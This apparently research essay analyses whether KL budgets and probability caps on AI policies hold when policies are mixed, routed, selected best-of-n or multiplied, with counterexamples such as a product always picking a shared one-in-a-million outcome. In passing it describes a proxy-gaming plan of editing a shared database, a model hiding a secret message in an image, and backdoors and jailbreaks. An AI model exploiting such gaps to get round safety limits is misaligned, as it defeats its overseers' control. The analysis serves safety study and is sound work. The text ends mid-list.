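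Trajectory caps fail in the same way. If each part goes to its bad side only once in 20 billion episodes, its trajectory cap is 100, the same as a quantilizer's with q = 0.01. Each part alone then causes disaster at most once in 20 billion episodes, but drawing a new part at every step still causes disaster in half of all episodes.

### Repairing the step-by-step mixture

A system can act one step at a time and still reproduce a single draw, provided that its weights take account of what has happened so far. By Bayes' rule, the weight of part i after some history should be

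wi·Pi(history) / Σ ws·Ps(history),

where Pi(history) is the probability that part i would have chosen the actions so far. In the left–right example, going right leaves part A with a weight of 0.01 and part B with 0.99, so the chance of disaster is back to 1%. For language models this is practical, since each model can compute its own probability for the text already written.

Computing these weights requires remembering earlier actions. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) defines a mixture by a draw at the first step and notes that there may be no rule based only on the current state that reproduces it. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the closest memoryless version, in which each part's weight at a state is proportional to its original weight times how often it visits that state. On average, the resulting policy visits each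 state and takes each action there as often as the original mixture does.

The KL budget survives this change. At each state, the mixture identity bounds the policy's divergence by the weighted average of the parts'. Multiplying by the expected number of visits and summing over states gives the weighted average of the parts' trajectory divergences, which is at most B. (The paper discounts later visits, which is equivalent to giving the episode a fixed chance of ending at each step.)

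Trajectory caps don't hold when the part is redrawn at each step. Suppose an agent handles payments in two steps, and the base turns off logging with probability 1% and then, independently, sends the money abroad with probability 1%. One part always turns off logging and otherwise follows the base. The other always sends the money abroad and otherwise follows the base. Neither part makes any trajectory more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base, and each has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base. Both actions happen together in one episode in 10,000 under the base, and in 1% of episodes under either part or when one part is drawn for the whole episode. If each part is equally likely to be drawn at each step, both happen in about 25% of episodes, roughly 2,550 times the base rate.

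Every episode passes through both steps, so the visit-based weights are equal, and the memoryless mixture does each thing with probability 0.505. If the second decision doesn't depend on the first, both happen in 25.5% of episodes, which is 2,550 times the base rate. The KL divergence is 3.3 nats, lower than either part's, so a developer who checked only the KL budget would see an improvement.

Another fix is to limit each part's divergence from π0 at every state, including states the part rarely visits. If KL(πi‖π0) is at most b at every state for every part, any weighted average of the parts is also within b at every state, however the weights change. The divergence over an episode of T steps is then at most T·b, because the expected divergences at each step add up. Part A could not meet any reasonable b, because its divergence on the right is 27.6 nats.

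A limit at every state is stricter than a limit on the whole text. A 500-token text limited to 0.01 nats per token has 5 nats in total, but the policy can't use them all on the one token where a change would help most. A limit at every state is also hard to verify, because nobody can check every state of a language model. If the limit is a cap on the probability ratio at each step, the accumulated limit soon becomes useless, since a cap of 1.1 per step allows a ratio of 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20, over 500 steps.

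Reversing the divergence would also help, but it would rule out part A. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use visit-based mixtures for safe reinforcement learning and measure KL(old policy‖new policy), averaged over the states that the old policy visits. They prove that a mixture of the old and new policies is never further from the old policy than the new policy is. Mixing cannot change which states the old policy visits, so the left–right problem does not arise. For the same reason, a budget on KL(π0‖πi) holds even when a part is drawn afresh at every step with fixed weights. Part A would exceed any such budget because on the right it never does what the base nearly always does, which makes the reversed divergence infinite.

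But the reversed divergence protects poorly against rare harms, which is why Cohen and colleagues defend the usual order. Suppose the base takes some action with probability one in a trillion. A policy that takes that action half the time, and otherwise follows the base, has a reversed divergence of only 0.69 nats.

### Todorov's composition rule

In one class of control problems, the right weights depend only on the current state, not on the history. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) builds optimal controllers for new tasks from controllers for old ones. The paper does not discuss budgets, but its rule for combining controllers is equivalent to drawing one at the start and using it for the whole episode.

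Without control, the system moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x), which corresponds to the base policy. A controller may substitute any other probabilities u(x′|x). It incurs a state cost q(x) plus KL(u‖p) at each step, and a final cost f(x) when the episode ends. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x onwards, and define the desirability of x as z(x) = exp(−v(x)).

The choice of u at each step is the standard KL-penalized problem, with −v as the reward and β = 1, so its solution is

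u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x)·z(x′) / Σ p(y|x)·z(y).

Putting this solution back into the cost gives what Todorov calls the linear Bellman equation:

exp(q(x))·z(x) = Σ p(x′|x)·z(x′).

The equation is linear in z, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Suppose several problems share the same p and q and differ only in their final costs fk, with desirabilities zk and optimal controllers uk. Define a new problem whose final cost is

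f(x) = −log Σ wk·exp(−fk(x)),

which is low wherever any one of the old final costs is low. At the end states its desirability is Σ wk·zk(x), and linearity extends this to every other state. Substituting into the formula for u* gives the composition rule:

u*(x′|x) = Σ mk(x)·uk(x′|x), where mk(x) = wk·zk(x) / Σ ws·zs(x).

The weights mk(x) change from state to state, which looks like the step-by-step mixing that failed in the left–right example. To see why it is safe here, multiply the optimal probabilities along a path x0, x1, …, xT. By the linear Bellman equation, each step contributes p(x′|x)·exp(−q(x))·zk(x′)/zk(x). The desirabilities in between cancel, which leaves

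Pk(path) = P0(path) · exp(−q(x0) − … − q(xT−1)) · zk(xT)/zk(x0).

Dvijotham and Todorov give essentially this formula for the probability of a trajectory under the optimal controller. It applies to the new problem too, with z = Σ wk·zk. Splitting the sum at xT into its terms gives

P*(path) = Σ mk(x0)·Pk(path).

The composite controller therefore behaves exactly as if it had drawn controller k with probability mk(x0) at the start and kept it. If every controller stays within the KL budget B when started from x0, so does the composite. The later weights are the Bayes weights. They depend only on the current state because the other factors in the path's probability are the same for every controller and cancel.

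For example, suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with positions 0 to 4 and exits at both ends. Uncontrolled, it steps left or right at random until it leaves. A left-seeking controller has a final cost of 3 for leaving on the right, and a right-seeking controller has a final cost of 3 for leaving on the left. The only other cost is the KL divergence. The left-seeking controller's desirabilities are 1, 0.76, 0.52, 0.29 and 0.05 from left to right. It leaves on the left 95% of the time, and its trajectory divergence is 0.50 nats.

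With equal wk, the two controllers have equal weights in the middle. One step to the left of the middle, the left-seeking controller's weight is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.29) = 0.73. Bayes' rule gives the same number, since that controller steps left from the middle with probability 0.73 and the other does so with probability 0.27. In this symmetric case the composite is the original random walk, so its divergence is zero.

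Other weights can produce a much larger divergence with the same two controllers. Suppose a rule picks each controller with equal probability in the middle, but next to either exit always uses the controller that seeks the other exit. The robot then wanders for about 23 steps on average instead of 4, and the trajectory divergence is 4.6 nats, nine times that of either controller alone.

The rule also holds for text. If each part is the optimum for a reward rk on the finished text, with the same base and the same coefficient β, then the mixture is the optimum for the reward β·log Σ wk·exp(rk/β), a soft maximum of the separate rewards. The optimum for the sum of the rewards is a product instead of a mixture.

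*Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Saxe, Earle and Rosman, 2016) turned the rule into a system for many tasks. The system learns a fixed set of tasks and expresses a new one as a weighted blend of them. For example, a simulated two-joint arm that has learned to reach individual points can reach for a rectangle without further training. When no blend matches the new task exactly, the system looks for the closest one.

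Their general formulation allows negative weights, as long as the blended desirability at the end states is never negative. Negative weights would undo the budget guarantee, because a negative number cannot be the probability of drawing a part. Suppose one part is the base and another is the base with a one-in-a-million outcome almost removed, so both have nearly zero divergence from the base. Subtracting the second desirability from the first leaves only the rare outcome, so the composite always produces it and has a divergence of 13.8 nats. The paper's practical shortcut sets negative weights to zero, which restores the guarantee.

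Saxe and colleagues also stack these systems into hierarchies, where a higher level can change the blend for the level below mid-episode. Each change amounts to a new draw, so the argument applies only between changes, and only if the parts' budgets hold starting from the states where the changes happen.

### Routers

When one part of a mixture is drawn at random for the whole episode, the mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of its parts' expected rewards, so it can't exceed that of the best part. Developers who want a higher reward use a router, which chooses a part according to the situation.

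A router that chooses one part per prompt, before any text is generated, can exceed an average budget only by a limited factor. Suppose half of all prompts are about code. One part diverges by 2 nats on code prompts and 0 on the rest, and another does the reverse. Each has an average divergence of 1 nat, but a router that sends every prompt to the part that diverges on it has an average of 2. In general, combining n parts that each have an average budget of B can give an average divergence of up to n·B but no more, because the router cannot influence which prompts arrive. If each part stays within the budget on every prompt, the combined policy does too.

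A router that chooses a model at every token can influence which states come next, so no multiple of B is guaranteed to bound the combined policy's KL divergence. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses such a router to combine language models with different specialities. At each token, every model proposes ten candidates. The router scores each candidate by the estimated reward of continuing with the model that proposed it, minus a penalty for that model's KL divergence from a reference model at that point, and outputs the highest-scoring candidate.

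The paper's theorem bounds how much reward the method loses compared with the ideal policy, but not how far the combined policy diverges from the reference. The penalty applies to the distribution of the model that proposed a token, whereas picking the best candidate produces a much narrower distribution. If the candidates are each model's ten most likely tokens, the output is deterministic, and its divergence is the negative log of the reference model's probability for the whole text. When the reference gives each of 200 tokens a probability of one half, the divergence is 139 nats.

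Better performance gives people a reason to route this way. With GPT-4 as the judge, the router's answers won or tied against those of the individual models in 55% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the models and the task. The lower end of that range is weak evidence because it includes ties, but the router's average rewards were also higher, and they rose as more varied models were added.

Some routers have a KL limit only on how they choose between models. *CITER* (2025) trains a router to choose between a large and a small language model at each token, and penalizes the router's divergence from a default way of choosing that reflects the two models' running costs. This keeps the routing close to its default but does not limit how far either model's text is from a trusted base.

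*HCPO* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the condition that works. It trains teams of agents for games such as StarCraft II, with a "conductor" that issues a new instruction at every state. Its guarantee of improvement subtracts a penalty for the conductor's largest KL divergence at any state, and another for the agents' divergences under each instruction. A worst-state limit of this kind would also keep a combined policy within budget under arbitrary routing. But HCPO measures each update against the previous policy, so the penalties limit the size of a single update, not the total distance from a fixed base.

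### Choosing after seeing the outputs

A system can also let every part produce a finished output and then keep the one it rates highest. Chakraborty and colleagues used this as a baseline, keeping whichever model's response had the highest target reward. As in a mixture, the final output always comes from one part, but here the choice depends on what the parts produced.

Caps then add up instead of averaging. The system can output x only if at least one part produced x, so the probability of x is at most the sum of the parts' probabilities:

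π(x) ≤ Σ πi(x) ≤ (Σ ci)·π0(x).

This holds for any selection rule, even one that picks the most harmful output. Ten quantilizers with q = 0.01 have a combined cap of 1,000, compared with 100 for a random draw among them. An event with a base probability of one in a million could therefore occur once in a thousand outputs instead of once in ten thousand. Best-of-n sampling is the special case where every part is the base, so each has a cap of 1 and the total is n.

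When the outcome is rare, a bad selector can nearly reach the sum. Selectors that rank outputs by a proxy reward are especially worrying, because an output that exploits an error in the proxy needs to appear only once among the candidates to be selected.

KL budgets grow in a similar way. Suppose the base policy takes some action with probability one in a trillion, and each of four parts takes it 1% of the time and otherwise follows the base. Each part's divergence from the base is then 0.22 nats. A selector that picks this action whenever any part proposes it will output it 3.9% of the time, which raises the divergence to 0.92 nats, slightly more than four times as much.

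If each of n parts is within a budget B, the divergence after selection is at most n·B + ln n + n/e. Selection makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under an even mixture of the parts. The divergence from the mixture is therefore at most ln n nats, and selection can multiply the contribution of outcomes that the mixture makes more likely than the base does by at most n. The n/e term allows for outcomes that the mixture makes less likely than the base does. These outcomes lower the mixture's divergence from the base, but the selector may avoid them.

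## Products can exceed any budget

A mixture that draws one policy for the whole episode is never further from the base than its most distant policy. A product of policies has no such limit, because two policies can each be close to the base while their product always gives the same outcome, however rare that outcome is under the base.

### Why developers multiply policies

Suppose a developer has trained one policy for reward r1 and another for reward r2, with the same base and the same β, and now wants one policy for both. Each trained policy is ideally proportional to π0·exp(ri/β). Raising each to the power 1/2 and multiplying gives

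√(π1(x)·π2(x)) ∝ π0(x)·exp((r1(x) + r2(x))/(2β)).

This is the optimum for the average of the two rewards, and it needs no further training. Other powers that sum to one give other weighted averages.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine language models this way. Users differ in how they weigh objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and training a model for every possible weighting is impractical, so the method combines models that were each trained for one objective. It always outputs the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, and they write that this kept them from measuring its KL divergence from the reference model directly. They offer sample outputs as fairly weak evidence that the method stays close to the reference model.

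Products also favour outcomes that suit every policy being combined. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe this as doing X and Y, whereas Todorov's mixtures do X or Y. They trained one policy to stack Lego blocks with a robot arm and another to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time and stacked the blocks in 3 of 10 trials. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10 trials.

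In a simulated version, one policy pushed a cylinder to a vertical line and another pushed it to a horizontal line. The combined policy pushed it to the point where the lines cross, although one of the two policies never left the cylinder near that point. The designers wanted this result, but it means a product can reliably do something that one of its parts almost never does.

### A counterexample with a million outcomes

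Suppose the base is uniform over a million outcomes. Part A is a quantilizer with q = 0.01, so it picks at random from its top 10,000 outcomes. Part B is the same except that it has a different utility function. Their top sets share exactly one outcome.

Any outcome outside either top set has zero probability under at least one of the parts, so its geometric mean is zero. The only outcome left is the shared one, which has probability 1/10,000 under both parts, so its geometric mean is also 1/10,000. Rescaling the probabilities to add to one multiplies this by 10,000, so the product picks the shared outcome every time.

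Each part has a KL divergence of ln 100 = 4.6 nats from the base, and the product has ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. Each part also has a density-ratio cap of 100, but the product makes the shared outcome a million times as likely as the base does. The rescaling causes all of this increase, since the geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than the larger one.

The product's divergence can exceed the parts' by any amount. Suppose q stays at 0.01 and one outcome is always shared while the number of outcomes grows. The product's divergence is 20.7 nats with a billion outcomes and 27.6 with a trillion, while each part stays at 4.6 nats with a cap of 100. So no function of the parts' KL budgets can bound the product's divergence, even when the parts are capped.

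Very small budgets don't help either if there are enough parts. Suppose each of a hundred parts gives zero probability to a different 1% of the outcomes and otherwise follows the base, except that one outcome keeps some probability under every part. Each part has a divergence of 0.01 nats and a cap of 1.01, but their geometric mean puts all its probability on that one outcome.

The counterexample works without exact zeros, but it needs very small probabilities. If parts A and B each give a total probability of one in ten billion to outcomes outside their top sets, the shared outcome has a 98% probability under the product, compared with only 0.3% if they each give 1%.

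### How much the parts overlap

The overlap of two parts is the sum, over all outcomes, of the geometric mean of their probabilities. It is 1 for identical parts and 0 for parts that share no outcome. Rescaling the geometric mean to sum to 1 divides it by the overlap, so for these quantilizers the product's divergence is exactly 4.6 nats plus the log of 1/overlap.

| Shared outcomes | Overlap | KL of even mixture (nats) | KL of product (nats) |
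|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (identical top sets) | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 100 (independent top sets) | 0.01 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 | undefined |

If the top sets are identical, multiplying changes nothing. If they are independent, each outcome in A's top set has a 1% chance of also being in B's, so the sets share about 100 outcomes. The product then has a divergence of ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, the sum of the parts' divergences. Disagreement between the parts moves a product further from the base, whereas it brings a mixture closer.

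When no outcome has positive probability under every policy, every geometric mean is zero and rescaling would divide zero by zero. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid this by allowing only opinions that give every possibility a positive probability. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that software that returns a neutral value in this case is following its own convention, not the multiplication rule. A developer who multiplies policies therefore has to decide in advance what the system does when the policies share no outcome.

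Overlap also affects how well a product performs in sequential decisions. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call the step-by-step product "optimistic" because it relies on the best future results for both rewards being achievable together. The error depends on the Rényi divergence between the parts at later steps. For equal powers, this divergence has order 1/2 and equals twice the log of 1/overlap. Haarnoja and colleagues had already used the same quantity to bound how much reward the combined policy loses.

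Hunt and colleagues derive a correction that, in principle, recovers the best policy for the averaged reward. The correction makes the product better at pursuing that reward but does not keep it near the base. The million-outcome example has only one decision, so there is nothing to correct. If each part's reward is 1 on its top set and 0 elsewhere, the best policy for the averaged reward approaches always picking the shared outcome as β approaches zero.

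### Averaging rewards and adding them

Powers that sum to one average the rewards. To add the rewards instead, the developer gives every part its full power and divides out the extra copies of the base:

π(x) ∝ π0(x) · (π1(x)/π0(x)) · (π2(x)/π0(x)).

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive the general rule. If part i has power λi, the base has power 1 − Σλi. For an average this is zero and the base drops out, while for the sum of two rewards it is −1. Without this correction the base would count twice, and the product would lean towards whatever the base already favours. (Under a uniform base the correction makes no difference.)

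Adding n rewards is the same as averaging them and dividing β by n. So a developer who multiplies ten parts at full power also weakens the KL penalty tenfold, perhaps without noticing.

A product of policies can exceed a KL budget even when the policies are identical. Suppose one outcome has a base probability of one in a million and a log weight r/β of 10, while every other outcome has a log weight of 0. The trained policy multiplies the first outcome's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2%. The policy's KL divergence from the base is 0.19 nats.

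The geometric mean of two copies of this policy is the same policy. Their product at full power has a log weight of 20, gives the outcome a probability of 99.8%, and has a divergence of 13.8 nats.

| Total log weight | Probability of the outcome | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 13.8 |

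Nearly all of the change happens between log weights of 10 and 16. The outcome's odds start at one in a million, and each unit of log weight multiplies them by about 2.7, so they become even at ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 units. Well below that point, the odds stay tiny even after another unit is added, so the policy looks almost unchanged.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows that as the strength s of a reward increases, the KL divergence grows at a rate of s times the reward's variance under the current policy. If the reward is 1 on a single outcome and 0 elsewhere, s is the outcome's log weight and the variance is its probability times one minus that probability. The variance is close to zero when the outcome almost never or almost always happens, and it peaks at 1/4 when the odds are even. In the example, the divergence grows by about 0.2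 nats per unit of log weight at a log weight of 10, by 3.5 at 13.8 and by 0.04 at 20.

The divergence of one policy is therefore a poor guide to the divergence of the product. If three copies of a policy each have a log weight of 5 and a divergence of 0.0006 nats, their product at full power has a divergence of 10 nats. The jump is larger for rarer outcomes. If an outcome has a base probability of one in a trillion and each of two copies gives it a probability of 1%, each copy has a divergence of 0.22 nats and the product has 27.6. Caps give a better guarantee, because if two identical copies each satisfy a cap of c, their product satisfies a cap of c².

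Liu and colleagues ran experiments that resemble multiplying copies of one part. At each token, they scaled the change that training had made to a base language model to 2, 5 or 10 times its original strength. In one task, the model had to rewrite arguments about student debt as prose without adding anything. With almost none of the trained change, it invented a point about low-income borrowers. At twice the trained strength, it did the task properly. At five times, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

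Increasing the strength can improve results. On a summarization task, a judge model preferred summaries produced at strengths above 1. Models retrained with a weaker penalty also improved, so the original penalty had been too strong. The token-by-token method also becomes a less accurate approximation above strength 1, which may explain some of the garbled text.

### Does agreement signal quality or a shared error?

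In the million-outcome example, the only outcome in both top sets could be exceptionally good, or it could be one that both utility functions score too highly. Suppose one function scores a factory's output, the other scores its safety record, and both use figures from the same database. Editing the database is one of the few plans that would put the factory in the top 1% on both scores. If that is the shared outcome, each quantilizer picks it once in 10,000 decisions, and the product picks it every time.

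The case for products is that independent judges rarely make the same mistake. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each put a 90% probability on greenhouse gas concentrations passing some threshold. If separate evidence raised each expert's probability from a much lower starting point, the group should be more than 90% sure. With two experts and a starting point of 50%, multiplying gives 98.8%. If the experts have all read the same evidence, their agreement adds no information, so the group should stay at 90% and the geometric mean is the right rule.

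Tammet and colleagues checked both cases in simulations where they controlled how the reports arose. When two reports of 80% rested on independent evidence and an even starting probability, the true figure was 94%, as multiplication predicts. The shared starting point must count only once, just as the base does in a product of policies. If the starting probability is 30%, the correct answer is 97%, and plain multiplication still gives 94%. (The paper says that plain multiplication is too high in this case, but for a starting probability below one half it is too low.)

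The arithmetic is the same as for the two identical policies. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million, and a positive test multiplies the odds of having it by 22,000. After one positive test, the patient has a 2.2% chance of having the disease. After a second, independent positive test, the chance is 99.8%. But if the laboratory has just printed the first result twice, the chance is still 2.2%, and multiplying the odds again would wrongly raise it to 99.8%.

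Real evidence usually falls in between. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends much smaller weights than full addition uses, because experts' evidence tends to overlap. It cites work from 2014 in which giving each of m forecasters a weight of 2/m did well on real data. These weights sum to 2, compared with 1 for averaging and m for full addition.

For policies, the value of agreement between the proxies depends on whether their errors are independent and on how many outcomes are truly good by both standards. Suppose 5,000 of the million outcomes are good, and each proxy's top 10,000 contains all of these plus 5,000 mistakes.

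- If the mistakes are independent, only about 25 are in both top sets. The product picks a bad outcome 0.5% of the time, compared with 50% for either part alone. Its divergence is only 5.3 nats, because the parts overlap a lot.
- If both proxies make the same mistakes, the product is wrong 50% of the time, and multiplying has achieved nothing.
- If the proxies measure different goals and no outcome is truly good by both, then every shared outcome is a mistake on at least one count, and the product picks nothing else.

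A small overlap is a warning sign, because the policies may share those few outcomes only by coincidence or because of a common flaw. Even a large overlap can reflect shared error as well as shared quality, so measuring it cannot show whether the shared outcomes are good.

Kalai and colleagues propose a safety method and argue that an output is more likely to be safe if several models would have produced it with similar probability. In one of their examples, a model hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking image. Inspecting the image cannot reveal the message, but the model that hid it gives the image a far higher probability than the other models do. Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may discard the best output, since a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

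They also discuss a simpler rule, which takes the median of the models' probabilities for each output and rescales these medians to sum to 1. The safe models' overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. If a majority of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by this overlap. With an overlap of 0.0001, as in the million-outcome example, a harmful output that each safe model gives once in 10,000 times could appear every time. Their actual method abstains when agreement is too rare, instead of rescaling.

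Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in several models. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Some already work on many models, so agreement between models gives little protection against them.

I expect learned rewards to share errors fairly often. Two reward models trained on ratings from similar people may both overrate the same surface features, such as length. Even with a single proxy, Kwa and colleagues' favourable results assume that the proxy's error is independent of true quality, and they say this seems not to hold in practice.

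Testing the policies separately is unlikely to reveal the problem. In the million-outcome example, a developer who examines 1,000 outputs from each quantilizer has an 82% chance of never seeing the outcome that the combined policy always picks.

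## When a product stays close to the base

Two policies can each be within 4.6 nats of the base while their product always picks the same one-in-a-million outcome. This cannot happen if the policies overlap enough, if their rewards have a limited range, or if the policies are Gaussians with the same covariance as the base. Each condition gives a different guarantee, and quantilizers can fail all three conditions.

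### Enough overlap

Take two parts with overlap a, and let m be their even mixture. The geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than their ordinary average, so √(π1(x)·π2(x)) is at most m(x). Rescaling divides the geometric mean by a, so the product π satisfies

π(x) ≤ m(x)/a for every x.

Summing this bound over the outcomes in a harmful event shows that the event is at most 1/a times as likely under the product as under the mixture. If both parts have a density-ratio cap of c, the product has a cap of c/a.

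For the two 1% quantilizers that share one outcome in a million, the overlap and the mixture's chance of picking the shared outcome are both 0.0001. The upper bound on the product's chance of picking that outcome is therefore 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, and the product does always pick it. If the quantilizers share half of their top sets, the overlap is 0.5, so no event can be more than twice as likely under the product as under the mixture.

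The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a sharper bound on the event's probability under the product, √(π1(event)·π2(event))/a. Suppose one part causes some harm 1% of the time and the other causes it once in a million times. With an overlap of a = 0.5, the product causes it at most 0.02% of the time, while an even mixture causes it 0.5% of the time. So a product of parts that mostly agree can suppress a fault that only one of them has.

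The bound on KL divergence takes a few more steps.

1. Split the log ratio as log(π/π0) = log(π/m) + log(m/π0). The first term is at most ln(1/a) for every outcome, so its average is too.
2. In the average of the second term, drop the outcomes where m is below π0, since they only lower the total. For the others, replace π with m/a, which is at least as large.
3. This leaves 1/a times the positive terms of KL(m‖π0). The negative terms of that divergence add up to no less than −1/e, because t·ln t is never below −1/e. The positive terms are therefore at most KL(m‖π0) + 1/e.
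4. The mixture's divergence is at most B, the average of the parts' divergences.

Together these give

KL(π‖π0) ≤ ln(1/a) + (B + 1/e)/a.

With B = 4.6 nats and an overlap of 0.5, the limit is 10.6 nats. With an overlap of 0.0001, it is nearly 50,000 nats, which is too large to be useful. Parts with caps have a much lower limit, ln(c/a), which is 5.3 nats at the first overlap and 13.8 at the second. The quantilizers reach it exactly.

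When only the parts' KL divergences are bounded, the division by a is unavoidable. Suppose the base gives a disaster a probability of one in a trillion and splits the rest evenly between red and blue outcomes. One part picks the disaster 1% of the time and otherwise a red outcome, and the other does the same with blue. Each part has a divergence of 0.91 nats from the base. The disaster is the only outcome they share, so the overlap a is 0.01 and the product always picks the disaster. The product's divergence is 27.6 nats, 30 times that of each part, and the ratio approaches 1/a = 100 as the disaster's base probability shrinks.

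The same proofs work for any number of policies raised to positive powers that sum to one. They don't cover products in which each policy is raised to the power one. Such a product can exceed the KL budget even when the policies are identical.

A developer can estimate the overlap by drawing outputs from one part, π1, and averaging √(π2(x)/π1(x)). The variance of a single draw is at most 1, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.01 or less. This is accurate enough to confirm an overlap of 0.5, but not to distinguish 0.001 from 0.0001, a difference that changes the guarantee tenfold.

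### Rewards with a limited range

Suppose each policy in the product is the optimum for a reward ri with the same β, and the highest and lowest values of each ri/β differ by at most R. A weighted average of the rewards, divided by β, also has a range of at most R. The product is the optimum for that average reward, so any KL bound that depends only on R holds for the product as well as for each policy in it.

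One such limit is R²/8. To prove it, we can increase the strength s of the averaged reward gradually from 0 to 1. The KL divergence then grows at a rate of s times the variance, under the current policy, of the reward divided by β. This variance is at most R²/4 because the reward divided by β stays within an interval of length R. Integrating s·R²/4 from s = 0 to s = 1 gives R²/8.

The same bound appears in differential privacy, the study of how much one person's data can change a system's output. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, credit it to Cesar and Rogers in 2021 and point out that it is tight only as R goes to zero. They derive the exact worst case,

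R/(e^R − 1) + ln((e^R − 1)/R) − 1.

For large R, the exact bound is close to R − ln R − 1. A reward between 0 and 1 with β = 0.1 gives R = 10, where the simple bound is 12.5 nats and the exact bound is 6.7 nats.

The million-outcome example shows the effect of a limited reward range. The two top sets are the same as before, each with 10,000 outcomes and one in common, but each part is now the optimum for a reward that equals R (after dividing by β) inside its top set and 0 outside.

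| R | KL of each part (nats) | KL of product (nats) | Product's chance of the shared outcome | Exact limit for this R (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.006 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.08 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 0.52 | 16.0 |
| Infinite (quantilizers) | 4.6 | 13.8 | 1 | None |

At R = 10 each part is almost a quantilizer, yet the product is closer to the base than either part. Under the averaged reward, the shared outcome has a log weight of 10. The other 19,998 outcomes in the two top sets each have a log weight of 5, and together they far outweigh it. By R = 20 the shared outcome outweighs the others combined. The product is still within the limit for R = 20, but its divergence is well above a budget of 4.6 nats. A limited range therefore guarantees a budget that depends on R, and this budget can be several times the divergence a developer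 measured on each part.

Quantilizers fail the condition because they give zero probability to everything outside the top set, which makes R infinite. A cap limits how far a policy may raise an outcome's probability, but keeping a product close to the base also requires a limit on how far the policy may lower it.

This suggests a small repair, which is to have each quantilizer follow the base in 1% of its decisions. The ratio of its probabilities to the base's is then about 99 inside the top set and 0.01 outside, so R is 9.2 and the product must stay within 6.0 nats of the base. In the million-outcome example, the product's divergence falls from 13.8 to 2.0 nats, and it picks the shared outcome about once in 300 times instead of every time. The guarantee for rare harms is still weaker than each quantilizer's, because an R of 9.2 only ensures that the product makes no outcome more than e^9.2,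 or about 9,900, times as likely as under the base, compared with about 99 times for each quantilizer.

### Gaussian policies

Controllers for robots often choose each action from a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the base is a Gaussian with mean μ0 and covariance Σ, and part i has the same covariance but mean μi. Its divergence from the base is

KL(πi‖π0) = ½ (μi − μ0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μi − μ0).

In one dimension, the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The log of each part's density is a quadratic function, and all the parts have the same quadratic term. Averaging the logs keeps that term, so the product is a Gaussian with the parts' shared covariance and mean Σ wi·μi. Squared distance is convex, so the product's divergence from the base is at most the weighted average of the parts' divergences.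 The product therefore stays within any divergence budget that all the parts meet.

For example, one steering controller might shift the base's mean three standard deviations to the left and another three to the right. Each has a divergence of 4.5 nats. Their overlap is only 0.011, which gives an overlap bound of more than 400 nats, but their product is exactly the base and has a divergence of zero. A small overlap is therefore a reason to check a product, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it.

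The guarantee covers only KL budgets, because a shifted Gaussian has no finite cap. At full power, the shifts add instead of averaging, so two identical parts that are each three standard deviations from the base give a product six standard deviations away, with a divergence of 18 nats.

The shared covariance is essential. Let the base be a standard Gaussian over two coordinates, and let each part be a Gaussian concentrated near a line, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across the line and 1 along it. The two lines pass one unit on either side of the centre and tilt towards each other by about one degree, so they cross 100 units away. Each part has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the base. The product is concentrated near the crossing, where the two lines are close together, and its divergence from the base is about 4,900 nats.

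### Products that limit copying

The most developed use of these bounds is in copyright protection. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted a model that rarely reproduces a work from its training data. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, its output distribution is within k bits of that of a "safe" model trained without that work. They measure the difference with either max-divergence or KL divergence.

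Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half and train two models, π1 and π2, one on each half. If each work appears in only one half, at least one of the models never saw it. A combined model that stays close to both is therefore close to a safe model for every work. They give two ways to build such a model from π1 and π2.

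- The minimum construction gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescales. Call the sum before rescaling z. It equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities.
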